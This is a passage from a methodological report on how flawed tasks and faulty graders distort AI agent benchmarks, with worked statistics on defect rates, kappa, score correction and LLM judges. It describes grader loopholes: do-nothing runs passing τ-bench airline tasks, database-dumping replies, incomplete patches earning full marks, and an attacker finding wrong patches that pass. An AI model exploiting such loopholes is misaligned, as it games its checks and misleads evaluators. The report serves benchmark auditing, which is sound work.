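For 8 flawed tasks in 100, the interval for the flaw rate is 4.1% to 15.0%, or between 15 and 54 of all 362 tasks. Adding the 82 flawed tasks already known gives 97 to 136 in the benchmark (19.4% to 27.3%), with a best estimate of 22.2%.

This is a stratified estimate, meaning the auditor divides the benchmark into groups, or strata, and weights each group's defect rate by the group's size. The engineers have reviewed every task in the suspicious group, so only the other group adds sampling error. The two groups require 238 reviews in total and give an interval 7.9 points wide. A simple random sample of 238 tasks with the same defect rate would give an interval about 10.5 points wide.

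The Wilson interval is most useful when defects are rare. If an auditor checks 50 random tasks and finds nothing wrong, the usual textbook formula, *p* plus or minus a margin, gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%, so a benchmark of 500 tasks could contain as many as 35 flawed ones.

The July audit could also have missed broken tasks. The filter screened all 731 tasks, which makes the audit more informative than a list of one model's failures, but OpenAI sent only the 286 flagged tasks for deep review. If 5% of the other 445 are broken, the total rises by about 22. Reviewing a random sample of those 445 would take little work and show roughly how many are broken.

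The 2024 screening used a random sample of tasks, and OpenAI's rule discarded 68.3% of them. The Wilson interval is narrow, from 66.0% to 70.5%, so this is a precise estimate of how often the rule discards a task. But the interval accounts only for sampling error. It doesn't correct for developers flagging sound tasks, and having them review more tasks wouldn't fix that.

### How much do reviewers agree?

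Whether a task is defective is partly a matter of judgment. An engineer who reads the surrounding code may infer a requirement that the description omits, and engineers differ on how much inference is fair to expect. Audits should therefore report how often independent reviewers agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two reviewers who call nearly every task defective will agree most of the time even if they choose the exceptions at random.

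Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected if each reviewer kept the same overall share of each label but assigned the labels at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Yao, Pang and colleagues reviewed three collections of automatically generated environments for training agents to work on a command line. For each environment, GPT-5.4 read the instruction, tests and setup files, without running anything, and chose one of eight verdicts. It judged 35.8% of the environments clean in TMax, 10.1% in TermiGen and 3.3% in TerminalTraj. The most common fault in all three was a weak test, at 40.4%, 51.4% and 67.2% respectively.

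To check these labels, the researchers gave 120 TMax environments to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, without showing it the first model's verdicts.

| | Claude: clean | Claude: defective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: clean | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4: defective | 11 | 94 | 105 |
| Total | 17 | 103 | 120 |

The models agreed on 100 of the 120, so *p*ₒ is 0.833. The probability of two "clean" labels by chance is (15/120) × (17/120), and the probability of two "defective" labels is (105/120) × (103/120). These add up to a *p*ₑ of 0.769. Kappa is therefore (0.833 − 0.769) / (1 − 0.769), or about 0.28. The observed agreement of 83% is only about six percentage points above the 77% expected by chance.

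Claude agreed with 94 of 105 "defective" labels from GPT-5.4 but only 6 of 15 "clean" ones, so the true clean rate may be well below 35.8%. If Claude's answers are weighted by how common each GPT-5.4 label is in the whole collection, about 21% of TMax would count as clean. This figure is rough because the Wilson interval for 6 out of 15 runs from 20% to 64%, and the researchers drew 15 environments from each of the eight verdicts, which over-represents the rarer defects. The two models chose the same one of the eight verdicts only 22.5% of the time. One environment can have several faults, so the breakdown by class is much less reliable than the division into clean and defective.

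Human reviewers can agree far more closely on a narrower question. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, had three people decide which of 369 existing tasks were eligible. All three agreed on 362 tasks, and kappa for each pair of reviewers was between 0.939 and 0.983. Eligibility seems to have depended largely on whether a task needed the live internet, which is easier to judge than whether a test is fair.

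For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI reports a 74% overlap between the categories of defect chosen by the engineers and by the agents. This doesn't measure how often they agreed that a task was broken, but the published totals limit that rate. Of the 286 flagged tasks, the agent-assisted process judged 200 broken and the engineers 249. If all 200 are among the 249, the two agree on 237 tasks (83%), the most possible, and kappa is 0.51. At the least, they agree on 163 tasks, and kappa is below zero. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so the 37 tasks outside their count were presumably borderline. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent-assisted process in 4.1%.

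### Automated auditors

Having five or six engineers review every task is expensive, so several groups have built AI systems to do the first pass. Two measures of how well such a system works are *recall*, the share of real defects that it finds, and *precision*, the share of its findings that are real defects. Both require a list of real defects, which is hard to write because the people best placed to do so are often the task authors who overlooked them.

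Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instruction, reference solution, test script and environment settings in a single prompt and asks it to look for inconsistencies. The model also merges findings that one repair would fix. On ScienceAgentBench, the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects that the BenchGuard project had reported. The best single model finds 10 of these, but that overstates its recall because the 12 exclude any defects that BenchGuard's own audits missed.

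BIXBench allows a fairer test because outside experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. Wang and colleagues later ran their own system, Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), on the same tasks. They also compared ABA's results with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had made without seeing those results.

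| Auditor | Compared with | Known issues found | Findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | expert revisions of BIXBench | 13 of 24 (54.2%) | 38.7% |
| BenchGuard, five models pooled | expert revisions of BIXBench | 20 of 24 (83.3%) | not reported |
| ABA | expert revisions of BIXBench | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 50.0% |
| ABA | maintainers' repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 58.3% |

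These numbers count only exact matches. They are also imprecise because they are based on only 24 issues. The Wilson interval for BenchGuard's 83.3% runs from 64% to 93%, and ABA's lead of two issues over a single BenchGuard model could easily be due to chance.

Pooling five models costs under $15 for 50 tasks, but it produces 383 findings to read, many of them duplicates. The last column understates precision because the experts' lists are incomplete. For example, all five models flagged the two discarded samples in the gene task, whose instruction the experts had not changed. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 unmatched findings in less than an hour. Most were warnings or minor clarifications, but the team kept 24 as strong candidates, which came down to five distinct problems.

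Checking ABA's findings by hand gives a more direct estimate of its precision. Reviewers checked 56 of the major issues it had reported across 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. In a separate check on SWE-bench Verified, where ABA could also read records of agents' attempts, they fully confirmed 23 of 25 findings.

A third system, COBA, is part of *AgentSuite*, a 2026 platform for evaluating agents. COBA uses fixed rules and a language model to compare the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer and the scoring rules. *AgentSuite* describes COBA as closely matching expert reviewers, and reports that flawed tasks can change the results of model evaluations.

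Wang and colleagues used ABA for the broadest survey so far, covering 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks. They reported a major issue in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers; 20.6% in benchmarks of agents and tool use; and 42.2% in safety and alignment.

These are rates of flagging, and an auditor's mistakes push them in both directions. False alarms make the rate too high and missed defects make it too low, so a rough correction is

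defect rate ≈ flagged rate × precision / recall

For the agent benchmarks, correcting the 20.6% rate for a precision of 73% and a recall of 66.7% gives 20.6% × 0.73 / 0.667, or about 23%. The correction is small because false alarms and missed faults nearly cancel, and both the precision and the recall were measured on other sets of tasks. In the recall test, ABA also used an older model and could read agents' attempts, which were not available to it in the survey. Still, a rate of about one in five is plausible for agent benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts disagreed with the grader on 92 of 496 tool-calling tasks, or 18.5%, though that figure includes faults in the graders as well as in the reference answers.

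Wang and colleagues also removed the flagged tasks from two benchmarks and recalculated the scores. The average score rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing any group of hard tasks would raise the average too, so the increase alone doesn't show that the tasks were unfair. A better test would compare scores within bands of similar difficulty, as OpenAI did in 2024.

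## How can a grader's verdicts be tested?

A task with a clear instruction and a correct reference solution can still produce wrong rewards if the grader misjudges agents' work. The most direct test is to give the grader work that someone has independently judged correct or incorrect and see whether its verdicts are right.

### Work with a known answer

Suppose an airline customer asks to move a flight to Friday and add one bag. A minimal set of known-answer tests for that task's grader includes four kinds of runs.

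| Test run | In the airline example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | moves the flight and adds the bag | pass |
| Do-nothing run | takes no action | fail |
| Near-miss | moves the flight but adds two bags, or none | fail |
| Equivalent | looks up the booking an extra time, then makes both changes | pass |

One test is to grade the reference solution. If it fails, the reference, the environment or the grader is broken. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), about a benchmark in which coding agents revive dead software, points out that a pass shows only that the grader agrees with the reference. The benchmark's developers found 28 defects in their graders, including 24 that rejected correct work and 2 that accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. They recommend suspecting the benchmark whenever several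 separately generated solutions agree with each other but not with the reference.

The do-nothing run takes even less effort, and it produced the 38% pass rate that Zhu and colleagues reported for an inactive agent on τ-bench's airline tasks. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a talk on the same work, Zhu reports that this agent beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 35%. The inactive agent passed 19 of the 50 tasks, all of them requests that an agent should refuse. Only 6% of the shop tasks call for refusal, so doing nothing scores far lower there. An agent that copies the whole database into its reply would pass another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, because on these the grader only checks for a piece of database text in the reply. Refusal tasks are worth having, since real customers do ask for things that the rules forbid, but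 they mean that airline scores should be compared with the 38% that an agent with no ability would get, not with 0%.

Testers can produce near-misses by editing the reference solution. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) drops the last change to the data, alters one written value, or has the agent claim success and write nothing. It also uses edits that leave the requested result intact but change something else, to test whether the grader detects side effects. Another test gives the grader a correct run of a different task. If that run passes, a person should review it, although the two tasks may just overlap.

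Testing a grader with equivalent solutions takes more thought, because the tester has to find a correct solution that differs from the reference in the detail on which the grader may be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does this for 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. Two models compare every test condition with the task description. If a condition seems to require more than the description does, a coding agent writes a "witness", a patch that follows the description but differs from the reference in that detail, and runs the tests on it. The audit counts an error only if the tests reject the witness. A model still judges whether the witness is a reasonable solution, so the method reduces subjectivity but doesn't eliminate it.

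The known-answer runs also need testing. One way to do this is mutation testing, in which software engineers break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. For a grader, this means deleting one of its checks and grading all the runs again. If no verdict changes, either another check covers the same fault or none of the runs depended on the deleted check. In the second case, the check could have been wrong and the runs would not have shown it.

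### Five gates for certifying a grader

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, combined these tests into a certification procedure. Most of the team works at ByteDance, and their main project was a system that writes graders automatically. To score it, they needed verdicts from existing graders that they could trust, so they first put those graders through five gates:

1. The grader accepts the reference solution.
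2. It accepts some of the test runs and rejects others.
3. When the testers delete one check from the grader, at least one test run exposes the deletion.
4. A person examines every verdict that differs from the expected one and decides whether the grader or the test run is at fault.
5. Three repetitions give the same verdicts.

The second gate is meant to catch graders that return the same verdict for every submission. *VerifierBench* (2026), which has language models write graders for 222 tasks, found that some of these graders failed every submission for their task.

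To test τ²-bench's grader, Zhang and colleagues edited the reference actions of 146 airline and banking tasks and ran each version in a fresh environment. The grader gave the right verdict on every test run for 89 tasks (61%). For another 33 (23%), it rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss, meaning a run that left out a necessary step or entered one slightly wrong value. On these 33 tasks, it caught an average of 53% of near-misses and gave the rest full reward.

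The other 24 tasks (16%) are all in the airline part. Their reference solutions change nothing in the database, so comparing databases cannot distinguish a correct run from one that does nothing. On 23 of them the grader checks nothing else, so the do-nothing run gets full marks. The successor therefore still has the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found in the original benchmark. These graders would still fail an agent that gave in and changed the booking.

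None of the 146 graders rejected an equivalent. This is weak evidence that they accept all correct work, because the equivalents only added something harmless, such as an extra lookup. A grader could accept all of these and still reject a legitimate solution that nobody foresaw, such as Claude's cabin upgrade.

SWE-bench Verified did better. The team tested 140 of its tasks with the reference patch, an empty patch and, where possible, the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. For 138 tasks, every verdict was correct in all three repetitions. The verdicts on the other two, both from SymPy, changed between repetitions.

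On Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its scientific offshoot TB-Science, Zhang and colleagues ran only the first, second and fourth gates. They had to leave out half of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks because the reference script failed the tests on 22, runs produced no verdict on 10, and one environment did not build. They attribute these failures to their own set-up and reasonably don't count them against the benchmark, but the graders for those 33 tasks remain untested.

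For the remaining 33 tasks, they cut the reference script short or damaged its output, for instance by multiplying a number by 1.1 or emptying a file. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 resulting runs. Inspection at the fourth gate showed that 34 of these 44 still met every requirement. Some cuts had removed only a line that printed a message. In one TB-Science task, a program that locates damage in a plate worked just as well after an edit changed "at most zero" to "below zero". The other 10 accepted runs were wrong. If all 89 rejected runs were also wrong, the tests missed 10 of 99 wrong runs, or about 10%, well below the third of all runs that they accepted. The same calculation for TB-Science gives 5 of 105, or about 5%.

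### Where official graders go wrong

Zhang and colleagues also audited three benchmarks they did not use for scoring. The table gives the defects they confirmed by running a test case through the real grader, as a share of the tasks they could test.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect | What the grader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 (39%) | accepted a near-miss, or passed the do-nothing run when comparing databases |
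| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | accepted a reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 (18%) | accepted damaged output |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 (14%) | changed its verdict on identical input |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 (8%) | accepted damaged output |

Agents' Last Exam has a separate grading program for each of its professional tasks. An AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of this code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model tried to refute each one, counting any doubt as a refutation, and 158 remained. The team ran counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36. Two proved wrong, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the team's environment. Including the defects that the team could not test would raise the number of affected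 tasks from 27 to 62.

In one confirmed case, a grader checked a data-processing job only by comparing five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". In another, a grader searched a statistical script for five text patterns without running it, and passed a solution that had replaced patients' survival times with random numbers. Graders failed correct solutions less often, but one gave 0 to standard syntax for SLURM, a widely used job scheduler for computing clusters.

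DeepSWE uses hand-written graders meant to accept any program with the requested behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest they examined. Even so, on 36 tasks an agent could leave out a whole block of the reference changes and still get full marks. Leaving out a single line also earned full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was only a comment or documentation. Some of the blocks may also have been unnecessary, though this is less of a concern than with single lines. A patch that omits a block is wrong only if the block did something the task asked for.

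MCP-Atlas uses a single language model to compare every answer with a list of factual claims, so any weakness in that model affects all 500 tasks. When the answer repeated the reference claims word for word, the model did not credit every claim on 25 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values that were 6% off on 40.

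Most of the defects in these official graders are false accepts, whereas graders written by language models tend to reject correct work. On Terminal-Bench, graders produced by Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and in *VerifierBench*, graders written by Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 526 of 1,566 correct pieces of work. The kind of error also depends on what a grader examines. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning, reports that programs that match mathematical answers are almost never wrong when they accept an answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, usually because of format or notation. Unit tests more often accept wrong programs.

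The shares in the table are a poor basis for ranking the benchmarks, because the testers searched some graders much harder than others. On SWE-bench Verified, removing one line from the reference patch revealed no false accepts, but writing additional tests, as described below, revealed them in 5.2% of tasks. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of the same benchmark in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker allowed to keep trying found a known-wrong patch that passed. Certification therefore shows only that a grader can tell apart the runs its testers thought to build, and Zhang and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient.

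### More tests for SWE-bench

Near-misses derived from the reference may not resemble the mistakes that agents make. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead collected submitted patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and looked for new tests on which these patches behaved differently from the reference patch.

For each task, GPT-4o read the description, the code and the existing tests. It then chose the file, the function and finally the line where a new test belonged, and wrote candidate tests. This cost an average of $1.60 per task. The researchers ran each new test on both the reference patch and the agent's patch. If the results differed, two researchers reviewed the case by hand and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

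One task from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covers only data points where both values are missing, while the new test removes a value from x alone. A patch from an IBM agent passed the original test but stopped with an error on the new one, because it dropped missing values from each input separately, which left two lists of different lengths.

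Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed new tests. The program that reads the test log to see which tests passed was also faulty. It misread entries that ran over two lines and sometimes mistook a test's description for its name. Correcting it changed the list of expected test results for 271 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. With both repairs, 169 patches that had counted as successes became failures.

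The ten leading entries each lost only 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, but scores were so close that 11 of the 45 entries changed rank. Amazon's Q Developer agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Seven of Amazon's accepted patches turned out to be wrong, compared with three of devlo's, so the two tied at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks, 18 of 44 entries changed rank.

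The figure of 26 tasks is a lower bound. The method needs at least one passing patch to compare with the reference, and at the time agents had solved only 81.6% of the tasks. It also finds an error only if one of the generated tests triggers it. A correct patch could differ from the reference in a way the description doesn't specify, and only the manual review prevents the method from counting such a patch as wrong.

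### Re-examining recorded failures

Known-answer tests show which mistakes a grader can make, but to find out how often it misjudges real runs, someone has to judge a sample of them again. In July 2026, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* rejudged 150 public runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The auditors drew the runs at random within groups, so that each benchmark contributed a fixed number and no single agent dominated the sample.

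GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each read every run, with its screenshots, and labelled it a genuine failure, a false reject, a broken task or unclear. For genuine failures they also recorded a cause. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs: all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the label or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. Neither group saw the models' answers or the other group's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final, and if they disagreed, a majority vote decided it. The remaining 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

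| Benchmark | Recorded failures | False rejects | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office forms) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

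Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (95% Wilson interval for the error rate: 10.4% to 22.0%). The kinds of error reflect how each benchmark grades. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, such as a correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. The designers of OSWorld's final-state checks had not expected some valid solutions, so the checks missed them. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that were not working.

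The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WebArena's interval runs from 10% to 42%, and even finding no errors in WorkArena is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* also reports that WorkArena's graders can overlook unwanted changes, a problem this audit could not detect.

The labels are uncertain too. On the 104 runs judged by both models and both human groups, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each marked 13.5% wrong, and the other human group marked 20.2% wrong. Agreement (kappa) was 0.59 between the two human groups but only 0.19 to 0.32 between a human group and a model. These runs include every run on which the models disagreed, so they are harder than average. Still, the low agreement between people and models is a reason for caution about the 46 labels that come only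 from the models.

All 150 runs were recorded failures, so the audit cannot say anything about false accepts, which occur only among recorded successes. This also limits what the audit says about scores. Let *s* be the published success rate, *w* the share of recorded failures in which the agent had really succeeded, and *a* the share of recorded successes in which it had really failed. Then

true success rate = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*w*

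The audit checked only failures, so it estimates *w* at 10.7% (16 of 150) but leaves *a* unknown. Such an audit cannot lower a score, even if the grader is too lenient. For a benchmark with a published score of 50%, correcting for *w* alone would raise the score to 55.4%, but if a fifth of the recorded successes were also wrong, the true rate would be 45.4%.

Nor is 10.7% the false reject rate, which is the share of *correct* runs that the grader fails:

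false reject rate = (1 − *s*)*w* / true success rate

If we assume for simplicity that no recorded success is wrong, a published score of 50% gives a false reject rate of 0.053/0.553, or about 10%. With a score of 10%, the same 10.7% applies to many more recorded failures, so the rate is 0.096/0.196, or about 49%. The same audit result can therefore mean that a grader rejects about a tenth of correct work or about half of it, depending on how often agents succeed.

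### Correcting a score for known error rates

If both of a grader's error rates have been measured, a short calculation gives an estimate of the true success rate. Statisticians usually work with the complements of these rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct runs that the grader passes (1 minus the false reject rate), and *specificity* is the share of incorrect runs that it rejects (1 minus the false accept rate).

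The runs that pass are of two kinds, correct runs that the grader rightly accepts and incorrect ones that it wrongly accepts. So

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true

and solving for it gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

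If a benchmark reports a success rate of 0.60 and its grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimated true success rate is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. At that rate, about 647 of 1,000 runs would be correct. The grader would pass 90% of those (582) and 5% of the 353 incorrect runs (18), for a total of 600, which matches the reported rate. The reported rate is too low because the grader rejects 65 correct runs and accepts only 18 incorrect ones.

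This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with newer methods. The algebra is the same for any grader that returns pass or fail.

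The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the work is correct. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the other numbers. Suppose the score of 0.60 came from 500 independent runs, and the two rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect runs that people had labelled. The 95% margin of error is about ±4 percentage points before correction and about ±7 after it, even with a *J* as high as 0.85. In training, according to Gupta and Joshi, random grading errors scale the learning signal by *J*, so a model learns more slowly as *J* falls, and not at all when it reaches zero.

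The rates have to come from a representative sample of real runs. The 53% of near-misses caught on those 33 τ²-bench tasks is unsuitable as a specificity because researchers constructed the near-misses, and agents may make quite different errors. An impossible result is one sign of unsuitable rates. If an agent scores 0.03 and the assumed specificity is 0.95, the corrected score is −0.02. Unless this is chance, the grader must be wrongly accepting less than 5% of this agent's failures.

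### When the correction picks the wrong winner

If a grader has the same error rates for two agents, the constant term cancels when one observed score is subtracted from the other:

observed difference = *J* × true difference

As long as *J* is positive, the better agent still comes out ahead, though by a smaller margin. This is why people often assume that grading errors do not matter for a ranking. The assumption fails if the grader treats the agents differently. Take two invented agents and a specificity of 0.95 for both:

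| | True rate | Sensitivity | Observed rate | Corrected with a shared sensitivity of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Agent A is 5 points better but appears 5 points worse, perhaps because it solves problems in ways that the grader's author did not foresee. Applying the same correction to both agents divides this misleading gap by *J*, which widens it to 6 points. Amazon's agent had seven wrong patches and devlo's had three, which may be a small real case of unequal error rates.

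*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much larger reversal. The experiment used exam questions, not agent tasks, so the true scores were known. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was far better at judging Qwen's answers (*J* = 0.38) than Gemma's (*J* = 0.09), and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 that wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead.

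Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes the false certainty, but it takes twice as many labels if each model needs a full set, and for biology it produced an interval more than 100 points wide. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with the success rate in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the grader's averages on the remaining runs and on that sample. For biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. On mathematics questions, where *J* was higher and more similar for the two models, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference, while the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were actually tied.

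Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims if *J* is low or differs between models. An interval for the difference between models that includes zero is not enough to justify using the same error rates for them, as the mathematics questions show. Error rates can also change as agents improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it judged became stronger. If a grader's error rates were measured on last year's agents, benchmark maintainers would need to label a new sample before correcting this year's scores.

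## What changes when a language model does the grading?

Benchmark developers use a language model as the grader, often called a judge, when they cannot write a program to check the outcome. Common cases are free-text answers, tasks in phone apps whose internal data the benchmark cannot read, rubrics with criteria such as clarity, and the agent's conduct during a conversation. For instance, a judge that reads the conversation can detect that the agent changed a booking without the customer's consent, which a database comparison misses.

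A judge can assess only what it is given, which differs between designs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges for web tasks, including the paper's own, the Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Screenshots | Agent's actions | Agent's final answer | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | all, or the last 30 of a long run | no | yes | no |
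| WebJudge | those most relevant to the task | yes | no | no |
| Universal Verifier | those most relevant to each criterion | yes | yes | yes |

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because the agent may have made it up. Some judges also have tools. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that builds its verdict from explicit checks, such as opening a file or inspecting the environment.

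Whatever the design, a judge needs three separate tests.

| Question | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Does it agree with people? | People label a random sample of runs without seeing its verdicts | Counts of each combination of verdicts |
| Does it agree with itself? | Grade identical input several times | Share of runs whose verdict changes |
| Does irrelevant information sway it? | Change only the presentation, or add an unsupported claim | Verdict changes beyond those from repetition alone |

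### Agreement with people

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, then compared 12 judges with those labels. No judge reached a precision of 70%, so by the experts' standard at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed were failures. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. (For a grader, recall is the same as sensitivity.)

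The benchmarks' own scripts had higher precision, 83.8%, but a recall of only 55.9%, partly because some required exact wording. The main argument for model judges is that they can recognise a correct answer in a form nobody foresaw.

Neither the language model judge nor the scripts ranked the agents reliably. On WebArena, experts scored GPT-4o at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL at 33.3%, but both a GPT-4o judge and the scripts ranked Qwen higher. The judge scored both agents too high (50.0% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for Qwen), and the scripts scored both too low (25.6% and 29.5%).

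Scripts do better when they can read an application's data directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a script and a judge applied the same checklists to 120 runs. The script matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge matched it on 95.

Newer judges make fewer errors, but still many. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods with five models on 931 labelled phone runs, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The type of error depended on the model. Among runs that at least four of five methods got wrong, GPT-5-mini had rejected 30 correct runs and accepted 18 incorrect ones, while Qwen2.5-VL had rejected 7 and accepted 71. GPT-5-mini often relied too much on the last screenshot and missed a success earlier in the run. Qwen2.5-VL often overlooked a condition of the task, such as that the car park had to be the nearest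 one.

The Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failed runs in one set and 8% in another, but it rejected 32% and 31% of the successful ones. Its kappa with human labels in the second set was 0.58, about the same as between two people (0.53 to 0.57). These error rates come from runs by a small model, Fara-7B, and probably don't apply to stronger agents. The Universal Verifier passed 71% of GPT-5's runs on WebVoyager tasks, but a judge that rejects 32% of correct runs and accepts hardly any wrong ones could pass at most about 68%.

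Researchers disagree about whether a judge's design or its underlying model matters more. When Rosset and colleagues gave the two older judges the same model as their own, GPT-5.2, false accepts fell but false rejects rose, and kappa stayed well below that of their own judge. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that a plain judge with evenly sampled screenshots came within 1.2 points of the best method for every model. Among the four strongest methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy, while the choice of method explained 11%. Both results make sense if the most important part of a judge's design is the evidence it selects. At roughly equal cost, the plain judge with GPT-5-mini reached 91.2% accuracy with 16 screenshots and 86.6% with 192 much smaller ones.

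The most useful measure of a judge depends on what the judge is for. Across 30 combinations of method and model, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how well it ranked agents, while precision, the measure that *AgentRewardBench* emphasises, had a correlation of 0.00. In training, both false passes and false failures can do harm. A phone agent trained with AndroidWorld's own script reached a best success rate of 54.6% on easy tasks, compared with 45.4% for one trained with a GPT-5-mini judge, although the judge was only 2.4 points less accurate than the script. That experiment used a single judging method and three training runs per grader.

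Human labels have limits too. Using their own guidelines, Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that *AgentRewardBench*'s experts had labelled successful and counted 8 as failures. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs with exactly the information the judge had, but without seeing its verdicts. This isolates errors of judgment, but it can't reveal a failure that the shared evidence doesn't show. When Rosset's annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes, or the verdict may have influenced them, a risk that blind labelling avoids.

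### When nearly all runs fall in one class

Many of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect runs as well as on the judge. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct runs and fails 90% of incorrect ones, and people label two sets of 1,000 runs.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 500, of which the judge passes 450 | 980, of which the judge passes 882 |
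| Incorrect runs | 500, of which the judge fails 450 | 20, of which the judge fails 18 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 86.9% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.24 |

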